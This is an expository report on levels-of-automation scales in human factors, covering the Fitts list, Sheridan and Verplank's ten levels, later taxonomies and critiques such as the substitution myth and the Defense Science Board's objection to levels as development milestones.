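# Levels of automation and the charge that they treat people and machines as interchangeable

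## What levels of automation are and what the dispute is about

A level of automation is a position on an ordered scale that describes how much of a task a machine does and how much a person does. The scale runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything, with different splits in between. Engineers use these scales for aircraft, process plants, remotely operated vehicles and cars. The levels are sometimes called "levels of autonomy". The scales come from human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines. They are one answer to the problem of function allocation, which is deciding which functions of a system a person performs and which a machine performs.

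Since the early 2000s, some researchers and one US Department of Defense advisory board have objected that the scales mislead designers who use them. Defenders reply that the critics are attacking a claim that was never part of the scales. Much of the dispute is about what the original texts contain, so this report covers them first.

### The Fitts list

Function allocation became a research subject in 1951, with a report on air navigation and traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for a committee of the US National Research Council. It runs to 84 pages and has ten authors, and most people who cite it cite a single page, on which eleven statements compare people with the machines of the day. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint it. People come out ahead on six counts:

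- detecting small amounts of light or sound
- perceiving patterns in light or sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part at the right time
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines come out ahead on five:

- responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely
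- performing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
- reasoning deductively, which includes computation
- doing many different things at once

Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and give the rest to the operator. Later writers nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

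Fitts and his colleagues were more cautious than the rule suggests. They warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and noted that cost, training, maintenance and the need to keep up skills might also affect the choice. By 1962 Fitts himself was writing that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list at all.

De Winter and Dodou ask why almost every study of function allocation still begins with the Fitts list, even though many people, including its own editor, have criticized it. They treat the list as a scientific theory that predicts which functions engineers give to machines, not as a guide to design. They conclude that it meets six criteria that cognitive scientists use to appraise models: plausible assumptions, a reasonable explanation, interpretability, simplicity, fit to observed data, and generality. Its main prediction, that engineers give a function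 to a machine once the machine outperforms people, matches practice in aviation, robotics and driving, where computers collect data and run routine control loops while people diagnose and plan. More detailed models of allocation cover more variables but apply to fewer systems. One that they discuss needed an elaborate model of the driver's mind just to time the messages that a car displays. They concede that some of the list's eleven statements are out of date, because by 2011 computers had overtaken people at certain perceptual tasks, including face recognition.

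This is a persuasive explanation of why the list has survived, but a weaker defence of the list than it seems. A theory can correctly predict what engineers automate even when the resulting division of labour is bad, for example because it leaves the operator bored and unprepared.

De Winter and Dodou make a stronger case when they turn to the rest of the 1951 report, which anticipated much of what later critics said. The report urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take control when it broke down. It warned that a pilot who relied too heavily on the autopilot might lose some skill in flying by hand. It also argued that operators should have active tasks, because activity keeps a person alert and informed. Its four possible roles for people in a future traffic control system already form a scale of levels: none, under fully automatic control;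 monitoring automatic control; performing the critical functions in a semi-automatic system; and primary control, with machines to analyse, transmit and display the data.

### The ten levels of 1978

The scale that most later authors copy came 27 years afterwards, from work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed what matters when a person remotely controls an undersea vehicle and its manipulators and sensors. They needed gradations of automation because distance delays communication. The operator sees the seabed late and each command takes time to arrive, so a computer on the vehicle must make the corrections that cannot wait, while the person can make slower decisions. Their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called this arrangement supervisory control. The computer acts by itself for short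 periods under restricted conditions, and a person monitors it, intervenes occasionally, and reprograms it.

The ten levels describe how one elementary decision within such a job is handled. They became famous in a reworded form, which appeared in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases both the original and the reworded version.

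| Level | Version of 1978 | Version of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the human takes every decision and action |
| 2 | The computer helps by determining the options | The computer offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | The computer determines the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow | The computer narrows the alternatives to a few |
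| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it | The computer suggests one alternative |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts |
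| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did | The computer acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only on request | The computer informs the human only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether the human should know | The computer informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

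At level 1 of the older version, the computer already carries out the action, while in the newer version it does nothing. At level 6, "plenty of time" in the older version becomes a limited time in the newer one. Paraphrases depart further from the original. For example, slides by Dawes (2020) credit the levels to the 1978 report and follow it fairly closely for levels 2 to 4, but describe level 1 as "no automation".

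The layout also changed, which matters more for the dispute. The 1978 table had one column for what the human does and another for what the computer does, with arrows linking the two, so a reader could follow the exchange step by step. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists the handful of verbs used in those columns as "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells". At level 5, the computer gets the options and selects one, the human approves it, and the computer starts the action. At level 7, the computer acts without approval and tells the human afterwards.

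The 2000 version dropped the columns and arrows and kept only the descriptions. Nearly every line now has the computer as its subject, so the list reads as a single scale on which the machine does more and the person does less. Someone who knows only this version could reasonably conclude that a level is just an amount of automation. The older table looks more like ten short scripts for a person and a computer. Still, the loss was limited, because the arrows covered one decision at a time and showed who acts next but not what a person needs to know to act well. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected.

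### Stages, and a second set of ten

The paper that simplified the table also added something to it. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work by the kind of information processing that a machine takes over, and later writers call these kinds stages of automation. There are four:

1. acquiring information, as when a radar scans the sky
2. analysing it, as when a computer projects where a storm will be in half an hour
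3. deciding what to do
4. carrying out the action

Each stage has its own range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another. The ten levels in the table fit the third stage, since nearly all of them concern choosing an action and getting permission to take it. A designer who uses the model picks a provisional level for each stage, then considers how that choice will affect the performance of the person who does the remaining work. After that, the designer considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

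Mica Endsley and David Kaber developed a different set of ten levels in response to a practical problem. Their 1997 paper describes how engineers commonly design automated plants by giving the computer every task it can technically do and leaving the operator with the rest. The operator then mostly watches, which people do badly. Kaber and Endsley call the consequences out-of-the-loop performance problems: people who have been relying on automation find it difficult to notice a failure and take over. In one of their examples, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot was unaware of the trouble until the autopilot itself gave out, and the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. The pilot had lost situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and projecting what will happen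 next.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) object that designers had treated allocation as binary, giving each task either to the human or to the machine. They propose intermediate levels of automation as a remedy and offer a taxonomy that lets the two share a task. The taxonomy has four functions: monitoring (scanning displays to perceive the state of the system), generating (formulating options or strategies), selecting (deciding on one) and implementing (carrying it out). Each function goes to the human (H), the computer (C) or both together (H/C).

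| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | H | H | H | H |
| 2. Action support | H/C | H | H | H/C |
| 3. Batch processing | H/C | H | H | C |
| 4. Shared control | H/C | H/C | H | H/C |
| 5. Decision support | H/C | H/C | H | C |
| 6. Blended decision making | H/C | H/C | H/C | C |
| 7. Rigid system | H/C | C | H | C |
| 8. Automated decision making | H/C | H/C | C | C |
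| 9. Supervisory control | H/C | C | C | C |
| 10. Full automation | C | C | C | C |

They intended the scheme for piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and teleoperation, because in all of these an operator has to manage several goals and competing tasks under time pressure. They tested it with thirty people in a simulated control task.

Like the 1978 scale and unlike the 2000 version, this one separates what the human does from what the computer does, though it has no arrows. Its numbers are best read as labels for ten arrangements in a rough order. Each of the four columns can be assigned to the human, the computer or both, which allows 81 combinations, and the taxonomy uses ten of them. Only the monitoring column moves steadily from human to computer as the numbers rise. Generating, for example, is done by the computer at level 7 but by both parties at level 8, and selecting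 is shared at level 6 but returns to the human at level 7.

### One storm, three classifications

Suppose an airliner is heading towards a line of storms. An onboard computer uses data from radar and ground stations to project their path, works out three detours and recommends one. If the captain presses "accept", the autopilot flies it.

On the 1978 scale, this is level 5 because the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. The four-stage model gives a profile instead of a single number: high automation in acquiring information, high in analysing it, level 5 in deciding, and high in carrying out the action. Classifying the system in Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy also requires knowing whether the captain can enter their own detour. If so, the captain and the computer generate options jointly, and the system is level 5, decision support. If the captain can only choose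 from the computer's three options, it is level 7, a rigid system. Neither of the other schemes distinguishes these cases, though the difference would matter to a captain who knows a fourth way around the storm.

Suppose one rule changes, and the autopilot now flies the recommended detour unless the captain cancels it within thirty seconds. The system moves up one level on the 1978 scale, to level 6, while in the four-stage model only the deciding stage changes. In Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, the computer now does the selecting, so the rigid system moves up two levels to supervisory control, and the decision support system moves up three to automated decision making. "Level 5" therefore means little until an author names the scheme, and the distance between two levels in one scheme doesn't indicate the distance in another.

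Before leaving its route, the crew ordinarily needs a clearance from air traffic control, and the controller has other aircraft to move around the same storm. An analyst could treat the clearance as a separate task with its own level, but none of the three classifications shows how a change in one task, such as a thirty-second limit on the captain, alters the other.

### Three claims to keep apart

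Objections to levels of automation tend to combine three claims that are better considered separately. Critics attribute these claims to the scales, or to the people who use them.

The founding texts give little support to the idea that a single level can describe a whole system, as when an aircraft or a car is called "a level 4 system". Sheridan and Verplank applied their levels to single decisions, and Parasuraman and colleagues expected one system to have different levels at different stages. Others have used levels more loosely. Researchers have also looked for ways to combine the levels across stages. One is "degree of automation", an ordering in which automation increases with a higher level or a later stage.

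One charge is that a level stays constant over time, so that a designer picks it once and settles the division of labour for good. This has some support as a description of practice. In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) says that designers have traditionally set both the type and the level of automation in advance and left them static, and traces many of automation's unexpected failures to that habit. The charge is doubtful as a description of the scales, which list positions but don't specify whether a system may move between them. Sheridan and Verplank's laboratory already distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the task over completely and may later take it back. Automation was later termed adaptive if the system triggers changes of level during operation, and adaptable if the operator makes them.

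**Functions can pass between person and machine without altering the work.** The charge that levels treat people and machines as interchangeable rests on this third claim. Critics call it the substitution myth, a phrase that de Winter and Dodou trace to Sarter and colleagues in 1997. They mean the belief that a machine can replace a person in one activity while everything else goes on as before. In the storm example, a captain who once worked out detours now has to judge detours that a computer has worked out. This different task requires some idea of what the computer took into account and whether its weather data are fresh, and it gives the captain less practice at finding a way round unaided.

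Hardly anyone in this literature defends the third claim in so blunt a form. Parasuraman and colleagues open their paper by saying that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is close to what their critics would write two years later. De Winter and Dodou also reject the charge against the Fitts list, because six of its eleven statements concern abilities that Fitts and his co-authors thought machines lacked. This shows that they did not think people and machines alike, but it does not fully answer the charge, because the substitution myth concerns what happens to the rest of the job after a function has moved, whoever was better at it. The open question is whether a scale of levels leads designers to assume substitution even when its authors reject that assumption.

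The three claims are logically independent. A designer could give every subtask its own level, let those levels change from minute to minute, and still assume that the person is left with the old job with a part removed. Another designer could study closely how a single level would change the operator's work, then fix the system at that level for its whole life. So evidence that levels can vary during operation counters the second claim but not the third.

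As an alternative to levels of automation, some critics propose studying people and machines as a joint cognitive system, meaning one unit that perceives, decides and acts. Others start from interdependence, meaning the ways people and machines rely on one another in shared work.

The main texts in the dispute, in order of date, are these:

- **2002.** Dekker and Woods, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, which argues that automation transforms human work where designers expect it to replace it.
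- **2004.** Kaber and Endsley, in a study of levels combined with adaptive automation, which lets the division of labour shift during a task.
- **2012.** The Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US Department of Defense, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, which objects to levels as a plan for developing military systems.
- **2013.** Bradshaw and colleagues, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which counts the scientific usefulness of levels among the myths.
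- **2014.** Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, in a meta-analysis of experiments on how stages and levels affect human performance.
- **2014.** Johnson and colleagues, *Coactive Design*, which sets out a design method built on interdependence.
- **2018.** Kaber, *Issues in Human-Automation Interaction Modeling*, the lead article of a special journal issue with commentaries from both camps. By then the sides had begun to blur. Kaber, a co-author of one of the taxonomies, went through the conceptual criticisms himself, and Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Sheridan also contributed, and EE World Online quotes him as doubting that anyone can make a science of function allocation for system design.

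## The objection that automation does not simply replace human work

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods asked engineers to give up function allocation, the practice of dividing work between people and machines. Many earlier critics had wanted better ways of dividing it. Dekker and Woods thought that better ways would repeat the mistake of treating automation as swapping one worker for another.

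### The argument of 2002

Dekker and Woods describe allocation methods as ways of deciding "who does what". The designer starts with a set of tasks and divides them between people and machines. In the storm example, the computer might plot detours, the captain choose among them, and the autopilot fly the plane. Dekker and Woods call this kind of allocation quantitative, presumably because it can vary only how much of the work each party does.

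Dividing tasks between people and machines in this way makes sense only if the tasks stay the same when they pass from one to the other, and if the designer can say beforehand what each is good at. Dekker and Woods reject both assumptions. De Winter and Dodou quote them as attacking the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses".

The Fitts list compares people with "present-day machines", so its compilers plainly expected machines to change. Dekker made the point that abilities are not fixed more clearly in a 2005 book, which de Winter and Dodou also quote: exploiting a computer's strength "does not replace a human weakness. It creates new human strengths and weaknesses". A pilot's skill at flying by hand depends on how often the pilot does it, which depends on what the designer gave to the autopilot. The allocation of tasks therefore partly determines the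 comparison of abilities that should guide it. The Fitts report contains the same observation about pilots, but the one-page list has no room for it.

Dekker and Woods base their argument on the factual premise that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They call these effects qualitative and conclude that no refinement of a quantitative method will capture them. They say developers should stop asking "who does what" and instead ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" Developers would then work on turning automated systems into "team players" that coordinate their work with people.

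The premises do not support the conclusion that allocation cannot help at all. If automating one task changes the rest of the job, an allocation that ignores the change will be a bad one, but somebody still has to decide whether the autopilot may fly a detour without the captain's consent. Dekker and Woods need the further premise that designers cannot foresee the changes well enough to take them into account. In the 2005 passage, Dekker adds that the new strengths and weaknesses arise "often in unanticipated ways". That is plausible, but a trial run can reveal changes that a designer failed to anticipate.

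### Whether the argument reaches the levels

In the abstract of their 2002 paper, Dekker and Woods give MABA-MABA lists as their example of a substitution-based method and don't mention levels of automation. But they warn against "re-inventing or refining" such methods, which suggests a more recent target. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens confirmed this in 2008 when they complained that Dekker and Woods, along with Dekker and Erik Hollnagel in a 2004 paper, had caricatured their model of stages and levels as "abracadabra". The 2002 title therefore seems to refer both to the older lists of what people and machines each do better and to the model of 2000, which its critics regarded as a magic formula. De Winter and Dodou, who defend the Fitts list, read the same paper as a rejection of function allocation in general and of that list in particular, so someone who knew the dispute only from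 their article might not realize that the stages-and-levels model was involved.

The charges do not fit both targets equally well. The complaint about "who does what" applies to the 2000 model, because Parasuraman and colleagues offer it as a basis for deciding "which system functions should be automated and to what extent". Their answer is much finer than a yes or no for each function, but the question is the same. The complaint about fixed strengths mostly does not apply, since the model sorts functions by type of information processing and does not rank people against machines. Whether the model leaves out automation's effect on the remaining work is harder to settle, and depends on what one expects a model to do.

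### Describing people in a machine's terms

A related complaint, older than the levels of automation, is that allocation methods describe people in engineers' vocabulary and so make them look like components. De Winter and Dodou quote Jordan, who wrote in 1963 that once people become comparable to machines "we do not really need" them, because a machine can replace them. Jordan accepted that the facts in every version of the Fitts list were correct, but he objected to comparing people and machines as rivals when they ought to complement each other. Fitts had noticed a similar difficulty the year before. He wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and an engineer could presumably build a machine from the model.

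Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, make this complaint more precise. They start from a finite automaton, a simple mathematical model of a machine. It has a set of internal states, a set of inputs it recognizes and a set of outputs, with rules that determine its next state and next output from its current state and input. When a person uses such a machine, they supply some of the inputs. If the machine doesn't recognize an input, it does nothing or returns to a default state. If it misreads one, it can enter a state nobody planned for. The designer must therefore assume that the user will interpret each output and respond to it in one of a few expected ways. In effect, Hollnagel and Dekker argue, the designer has to treat the user as another automaton. Their everyday example is a menu that restricts what its user can do.

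A captain whose screen offers three detours and an "accept" button has the same problem, because the captain cannot ask for the middle detour to be moved twenty miles further on. A scheme of levels can still describe this restriction. Endsley and Kaber's distinction between a rigid system and decision support gives a designer a name for it and a reason to consider removing it.

Hollnagel and Dekker trace the analogy between people and machines back at least to Newton, and specifically to Julien Offray de la Mettrie's 1747 treatise *Man a Machine*. They cite Fitts for an early version of the view that people compare badly with machines, and treat interchangeability as the basis of his list. They also quote page iv of the 1951 report, which says that engineers had perfected machines and "hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". According to de Winter and Dodou, the foreword warns on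 the next page against "exclusive use of the 'machine' model" of human behaviour in human engineering. So a version of the objection was already in the report. Describing two things in the same terms doesn't make them interchangeable, any more than weighing a pilot and an autopilot does. The shared terms become dangerous when a designer has no others, because the design then leaves out whatever they can't describe.

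### The substitution myth and the evidence against it

Klaus Christoffersen and Woods reject as a myth the idea that a machine's activities can stand in for human ones "without otherwise affecting the operation of the system". Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) quote this wording in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* and say the levels encourage the mistake. They argue that levels, as commonly understood, let people treat significantly different kinds of work, such as making a decision and carrying out an action, as if they were equivalent. This criticism concerns how people read the scales, and it is one of several reasons the paper gives for doing without them.

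They also explain why the myth is attractive. Someone watching from outside sees a person with a machine finish sooner or do better and concludes that the machine multiplies human ability, but the person using it notices that the task has changed. Writing an essay on a computer takes different skills from writing it with a pencil, and a power cut stops the work. A household robot may do a great deal "on its own", but its owner now has to set goals for it, watch its progress and correct it.

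Hollnagel and Dekker's account is more useful to a designer because it includes a condition under which substitution works. They describe a "substitution principle", the common assumption that a new artefact has only its intended effects. They write that it holds when parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. Replacing a light bulb with another of the same type comes close to meeting this condition. When parts interact, the assumption fails "almost by definition". People and machines at work nearly always interact, so on this account substitution nearly always fails. But because this conclusion follows from a definition, it does not show how serious a failure will be. An airline could not use it to predict whether a new display will take up an extra minute of each crew's day or contribute to a crash.

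Bradshaw and colleagues reproduce a table of the kinds of side effect to expect, which they credit to Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings (1997). A paraphrase follows.

| Hoped-for benefit | What happens in practice |
|---|---|
| Performance improves because a machine does what a person did | Practice changes, roles change, and people lose familiar and sometimes cherished habits |
| The machine takes work off the person | New mental work appears, often at the wrong time, and each advance becomes a reason to demand more, faster or more complex work |
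| The machine directs the person's limited attention to the right answer | The person has more threads to track and finds it harder to stay aware of everything that is changing |
| The person needs less knowledge | The person needs new knowledge and skills, and may lack the context to make a decision |
| The machine works autonomously | Success depends on team play with people and other machines |
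| The person needs the same feedback as before | New roles require new kinds and amounts of feedback |
| The system becomes more flexible | Features, options and modes multiply, bringing new demands, new types of error and new ways to fail |
| People make fewer errors | People, machines and whole work systems are all fallible, and new problems come from breakdowns in coordination |

Bradshaw and colleagues call the table's right-hand column empirical results, but it gives no frequencies or effect sizes. It states as a general rule what can only be true of some systems, since plenty of automation does reduce errors. The table works better as a checklist of things to look for than as a set of findings. Its sources are also less independent than a reader might assume from the number of citations. Woods co-wrote the 1997 chapter behind the table, the paper with Christoffersen, the paper with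 Dekker, and the 2013 article that cites the first two.

Woods also took part in one of the best field studies on the subject. Richard Cook and Woods (1996) followed anaesthetic teams as they adapted to new equipment for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. These patients' blood pressure can change rapidly, and the teams needed a display that let them see the changes and respond. Hollnagel and Dekker recount that the teams had to work around the new equipment to get one. Before every operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the pressure sensors both mechanically and electronically, chose which channels would appear in a window with a fixed scale, and called up that window on the screen. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up again each time.

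This is good evidence that new equipment can create work that wasn't part of the design, and that the people doing it may stop noticing it. It is weaker evidence about the total amount of work, because Hollnagel and Dekker don't report how long the set-up took or how it compared with the effort of using the older monitors.

Hollnagel and Dekker discuss a far more serious case under the heading of training, though it also fits the substitution principle. The Boeing 737 MAX carried software meant to smooth out its differences from earlier 737s for certification. Boeing insisted that pilots moving from the older models needed no further training, in effect claiming that their job had stayed the same. It did not tell pilots or airlines that the software existed. In two fatal accidents, the software took over and put the aircraft into a dive. Concealing the software caused much of the harm, so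 the case doesn't isolate the effect of assuming substitution, but it does show Boeing relying on that assumption when it decided how much pilots needed to know.

Experiments also support this objection. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) credits Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy with demonstrating in 1996 that people cannot simply "forget" a task once a machine does all of it. Parasuraman was also the lead author of the stages-and-levels model, so some of the evidence against substitution came from the people whom critics accused of assuming it. The 2014 article also warns against turning an active controller into a passive monitor, especially when society still holds that person responsible for the outcome. Responsibility may explain much of the work that remains after automation. When a designer moves a function to a machine, the captain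 still has to answer for the flight, and so has a reason to keep checking a task that others believe the machine has taken over.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a technician has 60 minutes of work on each shift, and a new machine takes over tasks that used to fill 40 of them. Pure substitution would leave 20 minutes of work. However, the technician also spends 5 minutes setting up the machine and 12 minutes monitoring it. The machine fails on one shift in ten, and dealing with the failure takes 30 minutes, which adds an average of 3 minutes per shift.

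| Work for the technician | Predicted by substitution (minutes) | With the added work (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the technician keeps | 20 | 20 |
| Setting up the machine | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring it | 0 | 12 |
| Recovering from failures (10% × 30 minutes) | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | **40** |

The machine saves 20 minutes, half of what the buyer expected, but it is still worth having if it is cheap enough. The technician's average workload would exceed the original hour only if the failure rate rose above about 77 per cent. The objection to substitution is therefore a reason to distrust the forecast rather than a reason not to automate.

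The 40 minutes is an average. The job takes 37 minutes on nine shifts in ten and 67 minutes on the tenth, which is longer than it took before the machine arrived. A supervisor who plans around the average will find the technician running late on the shifts when something has gone wrong.

It gets worse if the supervisor believes the original forecast and fills the 40 minutes that the machine seems to have freed. An ordinary shift then contains 77 minutes of work, and a shift with a failure contains 107. Woods and Hollnagel call this pressure the law of stretched systems. They argue that organizations exploit any improvement, such as a new technology, by demanding more intense and faster work, until the system is again running at capacity. On this view, a technician may never benefit from the 20 minutes that the machine actually saves.

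Dekker and Woods might still object that the table measures minutes, while they are concerned with changes in kind. The arithmetic gives them some support, because a slow loss of skill hardly shows in the average and becomes obvious only when the machine stops. Suppose that after a year with little practice the technician needs 60 minutes to recover from a failure instead of 30. The average workload rises from 40 minutes to 43, which a manager might not notice, but the bad shift goes from 67 minutes to 97.

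Someone who defends allocation can argue that the example supports refining the methods, since adding three rows to a table repaired the forecast and a careful designer could add them to any method. That works if the designer knows which rows to add. A day's trial with the machine would reveal the setting up and most of the monitoring, but not the loss of skill, which takes months, or the supervisor's decision to fill the spare time. The case for refining allocation methods is therefore strong for side effects that appear early and much weaker for those that appear late.

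### The reply of 2008

Parasuraman and colleagues devoted most of their 2008 reply to a separate dispute over whether concepts such as situation awareness are mere "folk models". They said less about their own framework, but they called the critics' description of it a caricature and pointed to several factual and conceptual errors.

The best evidence in defense of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens is the statement in their 2000 abstract that automation changes human activity, so a critic who says they believe in the substitution myth misrepresents them. The warnings elsewhere in the 1951 report support a similar defense of Fitts and his co-authors.

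If the theorists did not believe the myth, Bradshaw and colleagues point to the US Navy as an organization that did. They write that its "Human Systems Integration" program began from a belief that more autonomous machines would let the Navy run large ships with smaller crews. They give no figures for how the ships fared, so the example shows that the belief existed but not what effects it had. It also suggests looking for the myth among buyers of automation, who often justify the expense by the staff it will save and so have a motive to count the work a machine removes and overlook the work it adds. Boeing had a similar motive when it promised that pilots would need no new training.

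### Acknowledging a change and modelling it

Parasuraman and colleagues may have known that automation changes the remaining work, but the critics have a better argument if the model did not represent that change. A model that represented it would take a proposed division of labour as input and produce a list of the new tasks, the skills that people will need or lose, and the points at which the person and the machine must now wait for or check each other.

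In the technician's case, the 2000 model would record what kind of processing the machine had taken over, and at what level. But none of its four stages or ten levels covers the work of setting up the machine, watching it or recovering from its failures. Level 6, at which the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time, does imply that somebody must be watching, but not for how long or with what knowledge.

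The model's procedure also requires the designer to consider how well the person does the remaining work and how reliable the machine is. A designer who considered both seriously would find the 12 minutes of monitoring and the one shift in ten. But the procedure provides no way to work out such effects, so the designer has to rely on experiments, trials or experience of similar systems. The procedure therefore addresses the objection considerably more fully than a sentence in an abstract does, though it doesn't model how work changes.

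Engineers sometimes handle a known side effect with a rule instead of a model. A 2003 design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that users have an active role with meaningful tasks "regardless of the level of automation". The discussion attached to the rule explains that people cannot stay aware of a system passively, and that less involvement may slow their response in an emergency and eventually erode their skills. The standard uses the language of levels and, on the same page, rejects the idea that automation simply replaces human work. Because the requirement applies at every level, it implies that choosing the right level will not by itself keep the operator involved.

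Dekker and Woods have not modelled the change either. Their question, "How do we make them get along together?", is a good one, but the technician's employer could not have used it to predict 40 minutes of work. De Winter and Dodou make this criticism of all theories that stress how people and machines complement each other. They concede that such theories draw attention to things that designers overlook, but argue that they cannot be used to decide whether to automate a given function. The theories are also difficult to test, since nobody can compare how well they fit the data. The criticism is fair with regard to prediction, but a study like the one in the operating room can still reveal a side effect that no theory predicted, if someone carries it out while there is still time to change the equipment.

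### Whether designers can stop asking who does what

According to de Winter and Dodou, Gavan Lintern replied to Dekker and his colleagues that people who want to work with engineers cannot expect them to take seriously a proposal to abandon function allocation. Sheridan had remarked in 2004 that cooperation between people and machines had yet to be defined in useful terms. An engineer has to specify which component computes the detour and which control the captain presses. A specification that only required the captain and the computer to cooperate would leave out most of what a programmer needs to know.

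This is enough to refute the advice to stop asking how to divide tasks between people and machines, but not the reason behind that advice. A designer has to divide the tasks, but can treat the division as a first draft and ask what work it will create. The same designer can decide who plots the detour and then study what the captain must know to judge it.

Researchers who cite Dekker and Woods today seem to have settled on a milder position than theirs. Dekker and Woods told developers to stop asking "who does what", while their successors keep that question and add others, including some about ethics, which the 2002 abstract does not mention. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), which concerns groups of people and autonomous agents, cites Dekker and Woods for the view that allocation needs to move beyond "who does what" and give weight to ethics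 and cooperation. It also draws on a 2019 review by Emilie Roth and colleagues, who see allocation as exploring the trade-offs between alternative ways of dividing the work.

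## The Defense Science Board's objection to levels as a development plan

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommends that the Department of Defense (DoD) abandon levels of autonomy and adopt a different framework. The report appeared ten years after Dekker and Woods wrote for researchers and system developers, and it came from a body much closer to the people who buy machines. In 2010 the DoD had asked its advisers on the board to look for more aggressive ways of using autonomy in military systems. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Draper Laboratory led the task force.

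The Defense Science Board wanted more automation. It concluded that the armed services were neglecting proven techniques, such as automatic takeoff and landing, path planning, and automatic return to base when a communications link fails. It had no objection to planning ahead, since its terms of reference included a request for a roadmap, but it objected to roadmaps that use levels of automation as milestones.

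### Two separate reasons

The argument takes less than two pages, in section 3.2 of the report. The Board's task force had watched the services, and even groups within one service, spend considerable time and money defining autonomy and then reconciling the definitions. The resulting roadmaps listed the computer functions needed for a given level. The task force instead wanted goals that describe what people and machines can achieve together. For example, such a roadmap might call for an aircraft that replans its own route. The task force would prefer a goal such as moving an aircraft to a new target within five minutes, whether a person or the computer replans the route.

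The Board rejected the roadmaps partly because they rested on a misreading of the levels. According to the Board, Sheridan devised his taxonomy to describe how a person and a machine are interacting at any given time during a mission. The Board says readers wrongly inferred that autonomy means handing a complete task to a computer, that a vehicle operates at a single level, and that the levels are separate steps of increasing difficulty. The Board gets the history slightly wrong. It traces the taxonomy to Sheridan's early work for NASA and cites his 1992 book, the only reference in the section, but the ten levels come from the undersea study of 1978. Its reading of the levels is still sound, because Sheridan and Verplank did apply them to single decisions.

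The Board's other reason would hold even if everyone had read Sheridan correctly. According to the Board, research shows that a mission consists of functions that change during the mission, that many of them run at the same time, and that each can have its own division of labour at a given moment. An aircraft may hold its altitude unaided while a person aims the camera and a program suggests the next leg of the route. A milestone that assigns the whole aircraft to one level omits these differences. The Board does not name the research, but the claim agrees with the four-stage model of 2000, in which one system is also expected to have several levels at once.

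### The path from roadmap to brittle design

The Board argues that the roadmaps lead programmers working towards a level to concentrate on what the computer can do and neglect less visible functions, including displays that would confirm to operators and commanders that the machine is pursuing the mission's priorities. It says the resulting design is brittle, working in the conditions its developers expected but coping badly with others. The services then add staff to fill the gaps, and without those displays nobody trusts the system.

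The claim that roadmaps directed attention to the machine rests mainly on what the task force saw for itself. Its list of briefings includes a Marine Corps roadmap for unmanned ground vehicles, an Army roadmap covering 25 years, and an Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft that runs to 2047. But section 3.2 does not identify any of these plans, quote a milestone or give a sum of money, so a reader cannot check whether a level ever determined how engineers built a particular vehicle.

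The evidence that brittle automation does harm is stronger. Elsewhere in the report, the Board links new kinds of failure in more autonomous systems to deaths from friendly fire, and cites a study of lessons from the Patriot missile system after the second Gulf War. But Patriot entered service in the 1980s, long before the roadmaps that the task force reviewed, so the roadmaps cannot have caused its faults.

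Planners had expected unmanned aircraft to fly 20 surveillance orbits, but demand rose to 85, around the clock. The Board writes that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol, and that the Air Force had declared that manning its unmanned platforms was its most critical staffing problem. Data from the Predator, an unmanned aircraft, required 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of what it collected reached soldiers on foot.

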